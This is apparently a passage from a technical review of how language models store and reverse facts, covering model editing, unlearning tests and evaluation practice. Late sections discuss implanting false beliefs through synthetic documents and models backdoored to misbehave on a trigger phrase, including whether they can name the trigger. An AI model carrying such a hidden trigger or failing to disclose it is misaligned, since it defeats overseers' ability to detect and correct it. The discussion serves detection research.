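Suppose an idealised network uses the same vector for a person whether it reads or writes the name, and gives a fact the bilinear score $s^{\top} M o$. Training on a forward fact raises this score by adjusting $s$ and $o$. If the network has learned from other facts that the inverse relation uses the transposed matrix, the converse scores $o^{\top} M^{\top} s$, which is the same number and so rises by the same amount. The fact is then stored in the two people's vectors and the rule for reversing it in the matrices, which is about as close to a shared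 record as a network could come. If the network uses separate vectors for reading and writing, training on the forward fact no longer raises the converse's score in this way, because it adjusts the reading vector of $s$ and the converse depends on the writing vector.

The other weakness is entanglement, which means that learning about one entity disturbs the representations of others. Suppose that a layer with weights $W$ receives activations $\alpha$ for one person and $\beta$ for another, and produces the states $W\alpha$ and $W\beta$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the first person's state. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

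$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, \alpha^{\top},$$

and so changes the second person's state by

$$\Delta W\,\beta = -\eta\,(\alpha^{\top}\beta)\, g.$$

The product $\alpha^{\top}\beta$ measures how much the two sets of activations overlap. If $\alpha = (1, 0)$ and $\beta = (0.6, 0.8)$, the product is 0.6, so 60% of the correction meant for the first person also applies to the second. If each entity has a separate vector, training on one entity's vector does not change the others, as if the product were zero. But a network that builds its states from tokens will tend to produce overlapping activations for names that share a token, such as "Tom Cruise" and "Tom Hanks".

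Entanglement makes inconsistency harder to cure, because a step that brings one person's two states closer together may push another person's apart.

Wang and Sun then addressed both problems with a joint-embedding predictive architecture, a network that learns to predict its internal representation of the answer instead of the answer's words. The representation it forms when reading a name is also the prediction target when that name is the answer, which ties the two together. This network learned to reverse facts from left-to-right training, without reversed sentences or hidden words. Adding memory layers designed to keep the entities' activations apart improved it further. These results support their account well, although the changes could have helped for other reasons.

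### Tautologies that fill in the converse

A left-to-right language model can also answer some converse questions without any change to its design. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* used tautologies to raise converse accuracy to about 50% (the conference abstract gives 40%). The theory behind them shows how two entries can depend on each other.

The theory concerns a one-layer network whose weights form a table, with a column for each name the network reads and a row for each name it might write. For a single couple, Alice and Bob, the table has four entries. Forward training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the entry from Alice to Bob, here to 1, and the converse needs the entry from Bob to Alice, here called $x$. Tautologies such as "The name of Alice is Alice" set the entries from each name to itself:

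$$\text{without tautologies: } \begin{pmatrix}0&x\\1&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{with tautologies: } \begin{pmatrix}1&x\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Among the tables that fit the training text, gradient descent tends towards one with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that is low when the rows repeat a few common patterns. For the table without tautologies, the norm is $1 + |x|$, which is smallest at $x = 0$, so the network doesn't learn the converse. With tautologies, the norm is $\sqrt{5 - 2x + x^2}$ for $x$ up to 1 and $1 + x$ for larger $x$. It falls from about 2.24 at $x = 0$ to its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$, so the network fills in the converse.

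This sketch leaves out the comparison with other couples, which the full proof includes, but it shows why counting records can be awkward. The completed table has separate entries for the two directions, and someone could change one without changing the other. Yet all four entries are equal, and together they form a single pattern that links Alice and Bob. The relation word then determines which of them the model names.

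A network like this should tend to answer with the wrong member of the couple, and the fine-tuned language model did. Asked for Bob's wife, it often answered "Bob". It made this error nearly every time early in training, then less often, then gradually more often again. When trained with the plain tautology "The name of Alice is Alice", the model copied the name about 60% of the time and never learned the converse. It learned the converse only with the longer form "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and did best when each forward fact appeared six times as often as the tautologies.

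Name length mattered as much. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each person's "name" was a one-token number, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. Wang and Sun's account predicts this, since the network must combine more tokens when it reads a longer name and produce more when it writes one.

### Teaching a passing model one more fact

A high converse score can come from two separately trained entries, from entries that training has tied together, or from something close to a shared record. These behave differently when the model learns a new fact, so a tester could teach a passing model one with ordinary next-token training, in one order and with no tokens masked. The model should be able to answer the converse immediately if it has a general way of reversing facts, but should fail if it passed earlier because of masked exercises. It would have had no such exercise for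 the new fact in the converse direction.

The new fact should involve names that the model already writes fluently, so that unfamiliar names can't cause a failure. The model should also have no other way to reach the answer, a condition that the invented families don't quite meet.

To compare the internal states, a tester could use questions that start from different people but have the same answer. "In what year did Emily marry her husband?" and "In what year did Curtis marry his wife?" are both answered by the year of the same wedding. If training gave the year only in sentences about Emily, the model would have to get from Curtis to the marriage to answer the second question. Any distance between the states at the answer position would then be much better evidence of separate records, because it couldn't come from a difference in the answers. The tester would also need to compare different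 couples who married in the same year, to make sure that two states weren't alike simply because both led to the same date.

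## Editing a fact and checking whether its converse changes

Model editing alters one fact in a model through a targeted change to its weights. If the model answers all equivalent questions from a single stored record, editing the fact in one direction should change every answer. If it stores a separate record for each direction, the answer to the converse question should stay the same.

An edit replaces the fact $(s, r, o)$ with $(s, r, o^*)$. Suppose a researcher makes Rome the capital of Canada in place of Ottawa. Two converse questions are then relevant:

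- "Ottawa is the capital of" should no longer lead to Canada.
- "Rome is the capital of" should now lead to Canada.

Published tests score the question about Rome, which is harder to interpret than the question about Ottawa because the model has also learned that Rome is the capital of Italy, and the edit does not remove that fact. A model with one shared record per fact would have two records that mention Rome, and it could answer from either.

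### How a key-value edit works

Many editing methods treat the feed-forward block in a layer as a lookup table. When the network reads "The capital of Canada is", the block computes a list of numbers at the word "Canada", called the key. It multiplies the key by a weight matrix $W$ to get another list of numbers, the value, which later layers use to produce the answer. ROME (short for rank-one model editing) changes a fact in three steps:

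1. Run the prompt and record the key $k$ at the last token of the subject's name, in a chosen layer.
2. Keep all the weights fixed and adjust only the value at that position until the model answers "Rome". Call this new value $z^*$.
3. Change $W$ so that the key $k$ produces $z^*$.

The change to the weights is

$$W' = W + (z^* - Wk)\,\hat{k}^{\top}, \qquad \hat{k} = \frac{C^{-1}k}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k},$$

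where the matrix $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the edit has less effect on unrelated text. A question with a different key $q$ receives only the fraction $\alpha(q) = \hat{k}^{\top}q$ of the change. Guo and colleagues call this fraction the trigger strength. It is 1 for the key used in the edit and 0 for a key at right angles to it, if $C$ treats all directions alike.

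For an example with two-number keys and values, let the first number of a value support the old answer and the second support the new one. The forward question has the key $(1, 0)$ and the converse question about Rome has the key $(0, 1)$. Before the edit, both lead to the value $(1, 0)$, so the model gives the old answers, Ottawa and Italy. The researcher wants the forward key to produce $(0, 1)$ instead. With $C$ equal to the identity matrix, the edit is

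$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Question | Key | Trigger strength | Value after the edit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, as edited | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | new |
| Close paraphrase | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.8) | new |
| Looser paraphrase | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.8, 0.6) | old |
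| Converse | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | old |

The edit changes the answer to the forward question exactly as intended but leaves the answer to the converse unchanged. Multiplying the new value by the transpose $W'^{\top}$ gives back the forward key, so the new matrix contains enough information to go from value to key. But the network only multiplies by $W'$, so it never uses that information.

### Symmetry and synonyms

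Researchers usually check an edit by rewording the question and testing whether unrelated facts stayed the same. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, added two requirements. An edit to a one-to-one relation should also change the converse, and an edit should still hold when a synonym replaces one of the words.

They give an example of each from GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After ROME edited the model to make Rome the capital of Canada, it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". It still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", and still connected Ottawa with Canada. Another ROME edit replaced a dentist with a lawyer as the person to see about a toothache. The model then recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

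For a larger test of symmetry, Niu and colleagues edited 703 facts in the form "The capital of Canada is" and 234 in the form "Ottawa is the capital of". The model passed the converse test if it gave the name required by the edit a higher probability than the original name. For synonyms, they edited 568 people's fields of work and asked the model for their occupations. For example, after an edit that changes Anaxagoras's field to linguistics, the model should give "linguist" a higher probability than his original occupation.

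| Edited prompt | Equivalent question | GPT-2 XL, edited prompt | GPT-2 XL, equivalent question | LLaMA-2 7B, edited prompt | LLaMA-2 7B, equivalent question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Canada is" | Converse | 99.8% | 25.2% | 100% | 33.6% |
| "Ottawa is the capital of" | Converse | 96.4% | 23.7% | 100% | 33.4% |
| "Anaxagoras works in the field of" | Synonym | 99.8% | 52.4% | 100% | 58.4% |

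The low converse scores may still overstate the effect of the edits. A model that doesn't know a country's capital may happen to prefer the name the edit requires even before the edit, and the study doesn't report scores for the unedited models. Guo and colleagues found that two other models preferred the required name 20–22% of the time on similar comparisons before any edit.

The synonym results suggest that some failures come from the editing method. Step 2 of the edit rewards the model for producing "linguistics" but not "linguist", so the edit can leave the occupation unchanged however the model originally stored the fact. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. These results don't establish that, because an edit aimed at one phrase could fail in the same way on a network that stored the fact in a more general form.

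### Converse questions after an edit

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, built a larger benchmark called BAKE from facts in the Wikidata database. One edit makes Paris the capital of England. The forward question is "Which country is Paris the capital of?" and the converse is "What is the capital of England?", to which the model answered London before the edit. The benchmark uses open converse questions for 25 relations whose converse has a single answer, and only yes/no questions for another 20.

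The researchers kept an edit only if the unedited model preferred the original answer to the converse question, so scores on open questions start at zero. A later version of the paper adds newer models and editing methods. The table gives results for LLaMA-3 8B on the 25 relations with open converse questions. AlphaEdit is a 2025 method that changes the model's weights, WISE stores edits in a separate memory, and IKE puts the new fact and worked examples in the prompt without changing the weights.

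| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrase | Open converse | Yes/no converse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4% | 90.0% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 92.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 91.4% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE | 98.6% | 89.8% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
| IKE | 98.0% | 93.5% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

Methods that change a model's weights do about as well on paraphrases as writing the fact into the prompt does, but they almost always fail on open converse questions.

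The yes/no scores are much less informative. The right answer after an edit is always "yes", so a tendency to agree raises a model's score. Xu and colleagues report a starting score of zero here too, but Guo and colleagues point out that the filter covered only the open questions. Their own two models answered "yes" to 31% and 18% of the yes/no questions before any edit. AlphaEdit's 30% could therefore be very weak evidence that editing a fact also changes its converse.

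The model still has its record of London, which may be stronger than the new record of Paris, and this might explain some failures on the open questions. But if the edit had created a link from England to Paris, the probability of "Paris" should have risen even where "London" remained more likely. Xu and colleagues measured this in LLaMA-3 8B and found that, for most editing methods, the average probability of the required answer stayed the same or fell.

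IKE's result shows how much a conflicting fact alone can lower the score. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, and models can normally invert a fact given there almost perfectly if the people are invented. Here the model already knows a conflicting fact, and the score is only 52%. Even a perfect edit to the weights might therefore not score close to 100%, so 52% is a fairer standard for judging the other methods, though they still fall far short of it.

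Xu and colleagues sorted the answers that LLaMA-3 8B gave with IKE to the first 1,000 open converse questions:

- **The new fact.** Nearly half of the answers agreed with the edit.
- **The old fact.** Most of the others repeated what the model knew before. After an edit that made Hoagy Carmichael the writer of "Tainted Love", the model still named the real writer, Ed Cobb.
- **Something irrelevant.** A smaller number matched neither fact, such as "Air Canada Group" in reply to a question about a parent company.

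If a model still gives the old answer to the converse question after an edit to its weights, that would suggest the edit left the stored converse intact. With IKE, the old answer shows only that the model used its stored fact instead of the prompt, because IKE doesn't change what the model has stored. The irrelevant answers probably arose because the worked examples confused the model, as Xu and colleagues suggest. Reporting only the share of correct answers would hide the difference between old and irrelevant answers.

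### Where a diffusion model looks up a fact

The low scores could be specific to left-to-right models, which process the word "Canada" without access to anything written after it. Masked diffusion models use the text on both sides of a word. Guo and colleagues studied how two of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, look up a fact, and then tried to change that fact in them.

They used causal tracing, which removes information from a prompt and then restores parts of the network's internal state to see which parts bring the answer back. They first ran a prompt with only the object hidden, then ran it again with the subject hidden as well, restoring the subject's internal states from the first run. A score of 1 means the restored states fully recovered the probability of the correct answer, and 0 means they had no effect.

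| Part restored at the subject in LLaDA-8B | Score |
|---|---|
| First attention layer | 0.24 |
| The next eight feed-forward blocks | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.94 |

The researchers restricted what the subject's tokens could attend to in the first attention layer to find out what that layer contributes. The layer kept 84% of its effect when these tokens could attend only to the words that express the relation, and 21% when they could attend only to one another. The averages are imprecise, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points on the 84%, but the difference is large.

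The first layer therefore merges the wording of the relation into the representation of whichever entity is visible. Guo and colleagues call the result the factual access state, and the feed-forward blocks use it as their key. When they hid the subject and left the object visible, the object took the subject's role.

The key depends on the entity, the wording of the relation and the direction of the question. "The capital of Canada is" and "Canada's seat of government is" can produce different keys at the word "Canada". Questions about one fact therefore produce a range of keys, and an edit fitted to one key may have only a weak effect on the others.

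### Editing over many views

Guo and colleagues designed an editing method to cover more of this region. It generates several versions, or views, of one statement. Some views add a phrase such as "According to records", and some hide 40% or 70% of the words that express the relation. Forward views hide the object, while converse views show the new object and hide the subject.

For each direction, the method searches for a single value that produces the right answer in all the views. It then averages the keys from those views and writes the key-value pair into the weights with the same kind of update that ROME uses.

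The researchers tested this on BAKE's converse questions. A model succeeds on a question when it ranks the required name above the original one. The unedited models already did so for about a fifth of the questions.

| Edit | LLaDA-8B, converse | Dream-7B, converse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions, relation fully visible | 42.0% | 73.0% |
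| Both directions, relation partly hidden in some views | 63.2% | 83.6% |

Adding an explicit converse entry produced the first improvement, and hiding parts of the relation produced the second. The number of views doesn't explain the second improvement. When both versions had 14 views per direction, LLaDA-8B scored 63.8% with some relation words hidden and 42.0% with none hidden.

In LLaDA-8B, a forward edit had an average trigger strength of 0.61 on paraphrases but only 0.08 on open converse questions, so the real keys were almost as separate as those in the two-number example. Adding a converse entry raised the strength on converse questions to 0.56, and the full set of views raised it to 0.61. The strength on questions about other subjects was 0.03.

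These gains are in ranking two names, which is easier than writing the right one. The researchers separately tested freely written answers to forward questions, using 2,272 edits where the unedited model had been completely wrong. After editing, LLaDA-8B gave a fully correct answer to 17.6% of the edited prompts and Dream-7B to 23.8%.

For comparison, Guo and colleagues collected published results for methods of editing two autoregressive models, GPT-J and LLaMA-2. None raised scores on open converse questions by as much as three points. The comparison is loose because the models and edits differ, and BAKE's filter had set the starting scores to zero. Newer results are slightly better, with WISE reaching 9.0% on Qwen-3 8B, but they are still far below those of the diffusion models.

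The larger problem is that most of the autoregressive editing methods wrote only a forward entry, while the new method also wrote a converse one. A fairer comparison would edit the autoregressive model twice, once in each direction. Niu and colleagues' results suggest that this would work, since ROME changed at least 96% of capital facts whichever of the two names came first in the edited prompt. The main advantage of a diffusion model may be that an editing method can derive both entries from one sentence.

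The method installs a separate value for each direction, and installing the forward value alone leaves the converse unchanged, so the high converse scores are not evidence of a shared record. Guo and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a single key-value pair can improve only one direction, because the two questions require different words as answers. If anything, their results favour two records, at least in the layers they edited.

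### When the editor is at fault

An edit can also fail because the editor is badly designed. ROME searches for a value that makes one forward prompt produce one answer, and the search doesn't require that value to resemble what the model would have learned from ordinary text. The edit may also leave the old record in place and override it for a narrow set of prompts. The model would then still use the old record to answer a converse question, even if it had used that record for both directions before the edit.

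Niu and colleagues cite earlier research that found a mismatch between where causal tracing locates facts and where editing them works. In GPT-J, the two were almost uncorrelated. This suggests that an editor can install a new answer without changing the weights that held the old one.

The failure of so many methods does not answer the objection, because all of them learn from the forward statement alone, which makes their failure another case of the reversal curse. Even ordinary fine-tuning, which makes no assumption about keys and values, scored 96.4% on edited prompts and 0.3% on open converse questions on LLaMA-3 8B. This failure is much weaker evidence about old facts, which the model may have read in both orders.

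In small models with bilinear structure, editing a fact in the forward direction also changed its converse. An edit can therefore reveal a connection between the two directions when there is one, so an edit's failure to spread in other models is at least some evidence that the connection is missing. This evidence is weaker for large models, because the editor may have changed the wrong layer. If the model has no indirect route to the new answer, a forward-only edit that spreads is much stronger evidence of a shared record than a failure to spread is of separate records.

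A cleaner experiment would try to remove a fact instead of replacing it. A tester could choose facts that a model completes correctly in both directions, then weaken the forward answer without introducing another name. For example, the tester could make "Ottawa" less probable after "The capital of Canada is" and then check whether the model still completes "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". The tester would repeat the edit in different layers, and would also weaken the converse answer and check the forward one.

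As a control, the tester would make equally strong edits to other facts about Ottawa and Canada, since damage to the representation of either name could weaken both answers. If the answer to the converse question weakened only when the tester edited the fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital, the two directions would have to depend on something in common. If it never weakened, the tester would still need to show that the same editing method could detect a shared record in a model known to have one.

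## What the tests mean for evaluations of knowledge and capability

Before a tester claims that people can rely on a model for a fact, the model should answer every equivalent question about it correctly. Before claiming that the model lacks the fact, the tester should see it fail all of those questions. One question in one wording and one direction supports neither claim, because the model might do differently if the question were reworded or reversed.

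In the earlier example of 100 facts in five wordings, the right figure to use depends on the claim being made. The model is reliable on 60% of the facts, which it got right in every wording. It lacks at most 20%, because it got the other 80% right at least once. Its mean accuracy of 72% is the chance that it answers correctly when asked about a random fact in a random wording. If all five wordings start from the subject, even the 60% applies only to forward questions.

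Before claiming that a model lacks a fact, a tester also needs to try enough wordings. If only one wording in five brings out the fact, five wordings chosen at random will all miss it $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the time, and fifteen will all miss it about 3.5% of the time.

### Benchmarks

Most benchmarks ask each question once and report the share of correct answers. This is a reasonable way to compare models, since rewording usually changes the average by only a few points. The score gives much less information about individual facts, such as which SimpleQA questions GPT-4.1 would still answer correctly if they were reworded.

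The direction of the questions makes a similar difference. A benchmark with only forward questions would give GPT-5 full credit for the roughly 18% of encoded WikiProfile facts that it could reliably recall only in that direction. This would matter for an assistant that has to identify a product from a description, which requires the converse, but not for one that only has to give the price of a named product.

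A model can score well on multiple-choice questions without being able to produce the answers, or score badly despite having the facts. The order of the options can also affect the score. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested models that take both images and text as input, using questions from their own training data. Rotating the options lowered the accuracy of one model, LLaVA, from 99% to 88%. A version of LLaVA that had never trained on those questions did equally well in either order, so part of the first model's score came from memorising particular questions.

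Knowing why a model failed helps developers decide what to change. Calderon and colleagues argue that developers should use more training data or a larger model if facts are missing, and improve post-training if the model has stored the facts but can't recall them. They also point out that recall without thinking is useful in long answers, which may contain many facts. A benchmark that reports only scores with thinking would not show how well a model recalls facts without it.

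If the number of questions is fixed, asking about each fact several times makes the results somewhat less precise. With 2,000 questions and a true score of 70%, asking about 2,000 facts once each gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Asking about 500 facts in four ways each gives an all-correct rate with a standard error of about 2 points, if that rate is also 70%. A sensible compromise is to ask about every fact once and use the full set of equivalent questions for a random sample of facts.

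### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, for example to protect someone's privacy. Developers usually do this by training the model further on the facts it should forget, along with other material it should keep. A tester has to show that the model fails on every equivalent question, so the relevant score is the any-correct rate, and lower is better.

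Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, applied this standard to RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. They used nine paraphrases of each question, some with unrelated questions and answers in the prompt, and counted a fact as forgotten only if every answer was wrong. This raised measured remaining knowledge by 6–28% across unlearning methods, compared with asking one question.

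The score also rose by 17% for the original model, which had not unlearned anything, so the increase alone doesn't show that unlearning had only hidden the facts. The score after unlearning is more informative, because a model trained with negative preference optimization (NPO), a common method that trains a model against its old answers, still answered 50.4% of the questions correctly in at least one form, down from 78.6%.

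Converse questions expose larger gaps. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (*GONE*, 2026) took facts from Wikidata and trained models to forget them using only forward questions. Their score is one minus the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply, so a score of 1 means the reply contains none of those words. The table compares NPO with gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the old answers less probable.

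| Model and method | Forward, before | Forward, after | Converse, before | Converse, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 0.074 | 0.635 | 0.096 | 0.209 |
| Mistral-7B, gradient ascent | 0.253 | 0.985 | 0.364 | 0.322 |
| Mistral-7B, NPO | 0.253 | 0.992 | 0.364 | 0.730 |

In the second row, the model appears to have forgotten almost everything when asked forward questions, but it answers converse questions slightly better than before. The third row shows that this doesn't happen with every method, even on the same model.

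In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) found even larger differences. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget 25 facts about the loss of the US space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A forward question named the disaster and asked for a detail, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. The converse gave the detail and asked which shuttle it was. Each question had 15 variants, and a fact counted as known if the model's answer to any of them revealed it.

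| Method | Forward, trained on forward only | Converse, trained on forward only | Forward, trained on both | Converse, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 16% | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 8% | 96% |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Before unlearning, the model answered 92% of the forward questions and 100% of the converse questions correctly. RMU pushes the model's internal state in a random direction when it processes text about the topic, while JensUn trains the model to reply "No idea". The training set that included both directions also had more varied questions about material the model was meant to retain, so the added converse questions may not explain all of the improvement.

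The converse scores probably overstate how much detail remains. A model asked "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" can answer "Challenger" without knowing the number. The answer to every converse question was also the name of the topic, and the prompts included three related questions that might have hinted at it. A control question could replace 73 with another number. If the model still answered "Challenger", its correct answer to the original question would not show that it knew the number.

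Questions that described the disaster without naming it and asked for the same details give better evidence that RMU left those details in place. When Peleg and colleagues included these questions, the measured share of facts that the model retained after forward-only training rose from 4% to 80%. They also found that RMU disrupted answers whenever a question contained "Challenger" with a capital letter, even in an unrelated sense, but not when the word was in lower case. RMU seems to have disrupted the model's response to the name and left much of its knowledge of the event intact.

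JensUn's low converse score after forward-only training doesn't prove that the training changed a record used for both forward and converse questions. The trained model also failed every test question on other facts about the shuttle, while the original model answered 44% of them correctly, so the trained model may have stopped answering questions about the shuttle altogether.

### Why failing every question may not be enough

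A model can fail every question and still hold the fact. Dahal and colleagues included a method that leaves the weights unchanged and adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model that it doesn't know the answer. On Llama-3-8B, this method scored 1.000 on forward questions and 0.679 on converses, well ahead of NPO. The facts were all still in the weights, so the score measured how well the model followed the instruction. Testers should therefore report refusals separately from wrong answers.

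Singh and colleagues looked for suppressed knowledge by training models further on unrelated material. One method had reduced the any-correct rate on a set of historical facts to 2%, but the rate rose to 51% after the extra training. The new material didn't contain those facts, so the model must have kept much of what it needed to answer. With JensUn, the rate rose only from 0% to 3%. This makes it more plausible that JensUn removed the facts, although another kind of training might still bring them back.

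A model that had never learned the facts would still give some correct answers. In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured this with 400 questions about invented authors, reworded in five categories. They compared unlearned models with a reference model trained only on the material the unlearned models were meant to keep. One score counts replies that contain the correct answer, and the other measures how many of the correct answer's words appear in the reply.

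| Model | Contains the answer | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.27% | 0.445 |
| Never trained on the facts | 0.32% | 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.00% | 0.268 |
| Cascade | 0.10% | 0.043 |

NPO's overlap of 0.268 is not evidence of remaining knowledge, though the paper treats it as a sign that the model still partly recovers the answers. The reference model scores higher without having seen them, perhaps because answers share words with the questions and with one another. Cascade's much lower overlap doesn't show better forgetting either, since a model that refuses or changes the subject would also score low. Even the first score is limited, because the model found fewer than 10% of the answers by this measure before unlearning.

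The same baseline matters for interpreting an apparent recovery in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*. On 13% of the forgotten questions, unlearned versions of LLaVA answered incorrectly in the original option order but correctly in every variant. This need not indicate hidden knowledge, because a model retrained without those questions did the same on 26% of them. For another model, Qwen, the figures were 4% for the unlearned versions and 0% for the retrained one. The researchers found no sign of hidden knowledge in their main experiments.

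Retraining a large model without a few facts is usually too expensive. A tester can instead use planted facts, or ask similar questions about invented people and events that the model can't know. Testing more facts also gives a more precise estimate of what the model knows. If a model fails on all 25 facts in a test, it could still know up to about 11% of similar facts, based on a one-sided 95% confidence limit.

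### Testing implanted facts

The opposite problem arises when developers add a fact and want to know whether the model really uses it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. These ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared a persuasive prompt, the editing method AlphaEdit, and further training on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

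They combined three kinds of test:

- **Generality.** The model had to use the fact in a related task. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, one task was to write code for a smart oven, and another was to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** The researchers told the model that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles, or had another model argue against the fact over four turns.
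- **Internal representation.** A linear probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified statements of the implanted fact.

Prompted models generally passed the tests of generality, and the standard probe indicated that they believed the fact, but they often abandoned it when challenged. Models edited with AlphaEdit did poorly on generality and robustness to challenges. Models trained on documents did well on generality, robustness and the probe for most facts, but worse for the most absurd ones. A tester who had checked only generality would have rated prompting and document training about equally.

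A stricter probe gave a different result for many of the facts that had passed. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained probes to separate false statements from true ones, testing each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes identified most of the implanted false facts. They missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five dated earlier. Separating the two groups doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the false facts, since the probes might be detecting a quirk of the synthetic documents.

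None of the main tests was a converse question, and many of the facts don't have a suitable one. For example, "What bakes at 450°F?" has many correct answers. Even with one-to-one facts, the documents would probably state them in both orders, so the model could answer the converse from a second record it learned directly. The documents also drew on a long description of a world in which the fact was true, including some of its consequences, so success on related questions may partly come from training on similar material. A cleaner test would implant one-to-one facts, state them in only one order, and leave the tested consequences out of the documents.

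### Asking a model about its own training

Questions about a model's own behaviour can also be converse questions. Suppose training has taught a model to behave badly whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The training examples go from the phrase to the behaviour, but answering "What sets this behaviour off?" requires going from the behaviour to the phrase.

Models can sometimes describe behaviour that they learned only from examples. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) credits this finding to a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, *Tell me about yourself*. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found something similar in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, when they trained GPT-4.1 to behave harmfully and then realigned it. The model rated itself as more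 harmful after the harmful training than before it or after realignment. But a model can answer a question about how it behaves without having to start from the behaviour and name its cause.

According to *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), Betley and colleagues found that models failed to name the phrase that triggered a trained behaviour, and they attributed this failure to the reversal curse. Adding reversed training examples helped larger models. This fits the explanation, but reversed examples put the trigger phrase in the answer, so they teach the missing direction directly. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the models could already have worked out the phrase.

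Shen and colleagues repeated the test on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They scored the overlap between the true phrase and the best of up to 200 guesses, where 1 is a perfect match. Both models scored 0 after ordinary training, and 0.02 and 0.042 with reversed examples. They suggest that smaller models may lack the necessary reasoning ability, so the order of the training examples may not be the only obstacle.

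The researchers then rewarded the models for guesses that triggered the behaviour, and the models became much better at naming the phrase. The reward depended on testing each guess, so the training could have taught the models the answer through search. This method is useful for finding a hidden cause, but it doesn't show that the models had already stored the link from the behaviour to the phrase.

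If a model says it knows of nothing that would make it behave badly, its answer is weak evidence that no such cause exists. A tester should ask the same question of a similar model in which someone has deliberately planted a cause of bad behavior. If that model also fails to name the cause, the question can't detect that kind of cause.

### From results to the next test

The table shows which conclusions common patterns of results support and which test would be most useful next. "Converse wrong" means that the model failed an open converse question when answering without thinking, although it answered the forward question correctly and could invert the fact when given it in the prompt.

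| Pattern of results | What it supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and converse both wrong | The fact is missing, or the model can't retrieve it or refuses to answer | Have the model complete a passage that states the fact, and count refusals |
| Forward right in only some wordings | The model holds something about the fact, but recall is unreliable | Check the paraphrases, then repeat one wording to measure chance variation |
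| Forward and converse both right | The model can use the fact from both sides, with one record or two | Teach it a new fact in one order, or edit one direction |
| Converse wrong, multiple choice right | The model can recognise the answer, perhaps by checking the options with forward links | Check whether forward probabilities predict its wrong choices |
| Converse wrong, right with thinking | The model can find the answer through better recall or by searching candidates | Replace the thinking with meaningless text of the same length |
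| Converse wrong, probe finds the name | The hidden states contain information that doesn't reach the answer | Change those states and see whether the answer changes |
| Converse wrong, probe finds nothing | The name may be absent, or the probe may have missed it | Try the same probe on facts trained in both orders |
| A forward edit also changes the converse | The two directions may depend on something in common | Rule out indirect routes and make equally strong control edits |
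| A forward edit leaves the converse unchanged | The records may be separate, or the edit may be too narrow | Try the editor on a model known to link the two directions |

### What to report

An evaluation should give readers enough detail to see which claim its scores support:

- The exact questions, the direction of each one, and how the tester checked that they were equivalent.
- Mean accuracy, the all-correct rate and the any-correct rate, with the number of facts and wordings.
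- The number of facts the model got right in both directions, forward only, converse only and neither.
- Wrong answers, refusals and meaningless text as separate counts. Singh and colleagues recommend a judging model over word overlap, and the tester should check a sample of its verdicts by hand.
- Results for the same questions before any edit or unlearning, and for a model that never learned the facts, where possible.
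- For unlearning, average accuracy on the facts the model should keep, including closely related ones.
- Whether the model could think, search or see answer options, and how many attempts it had.
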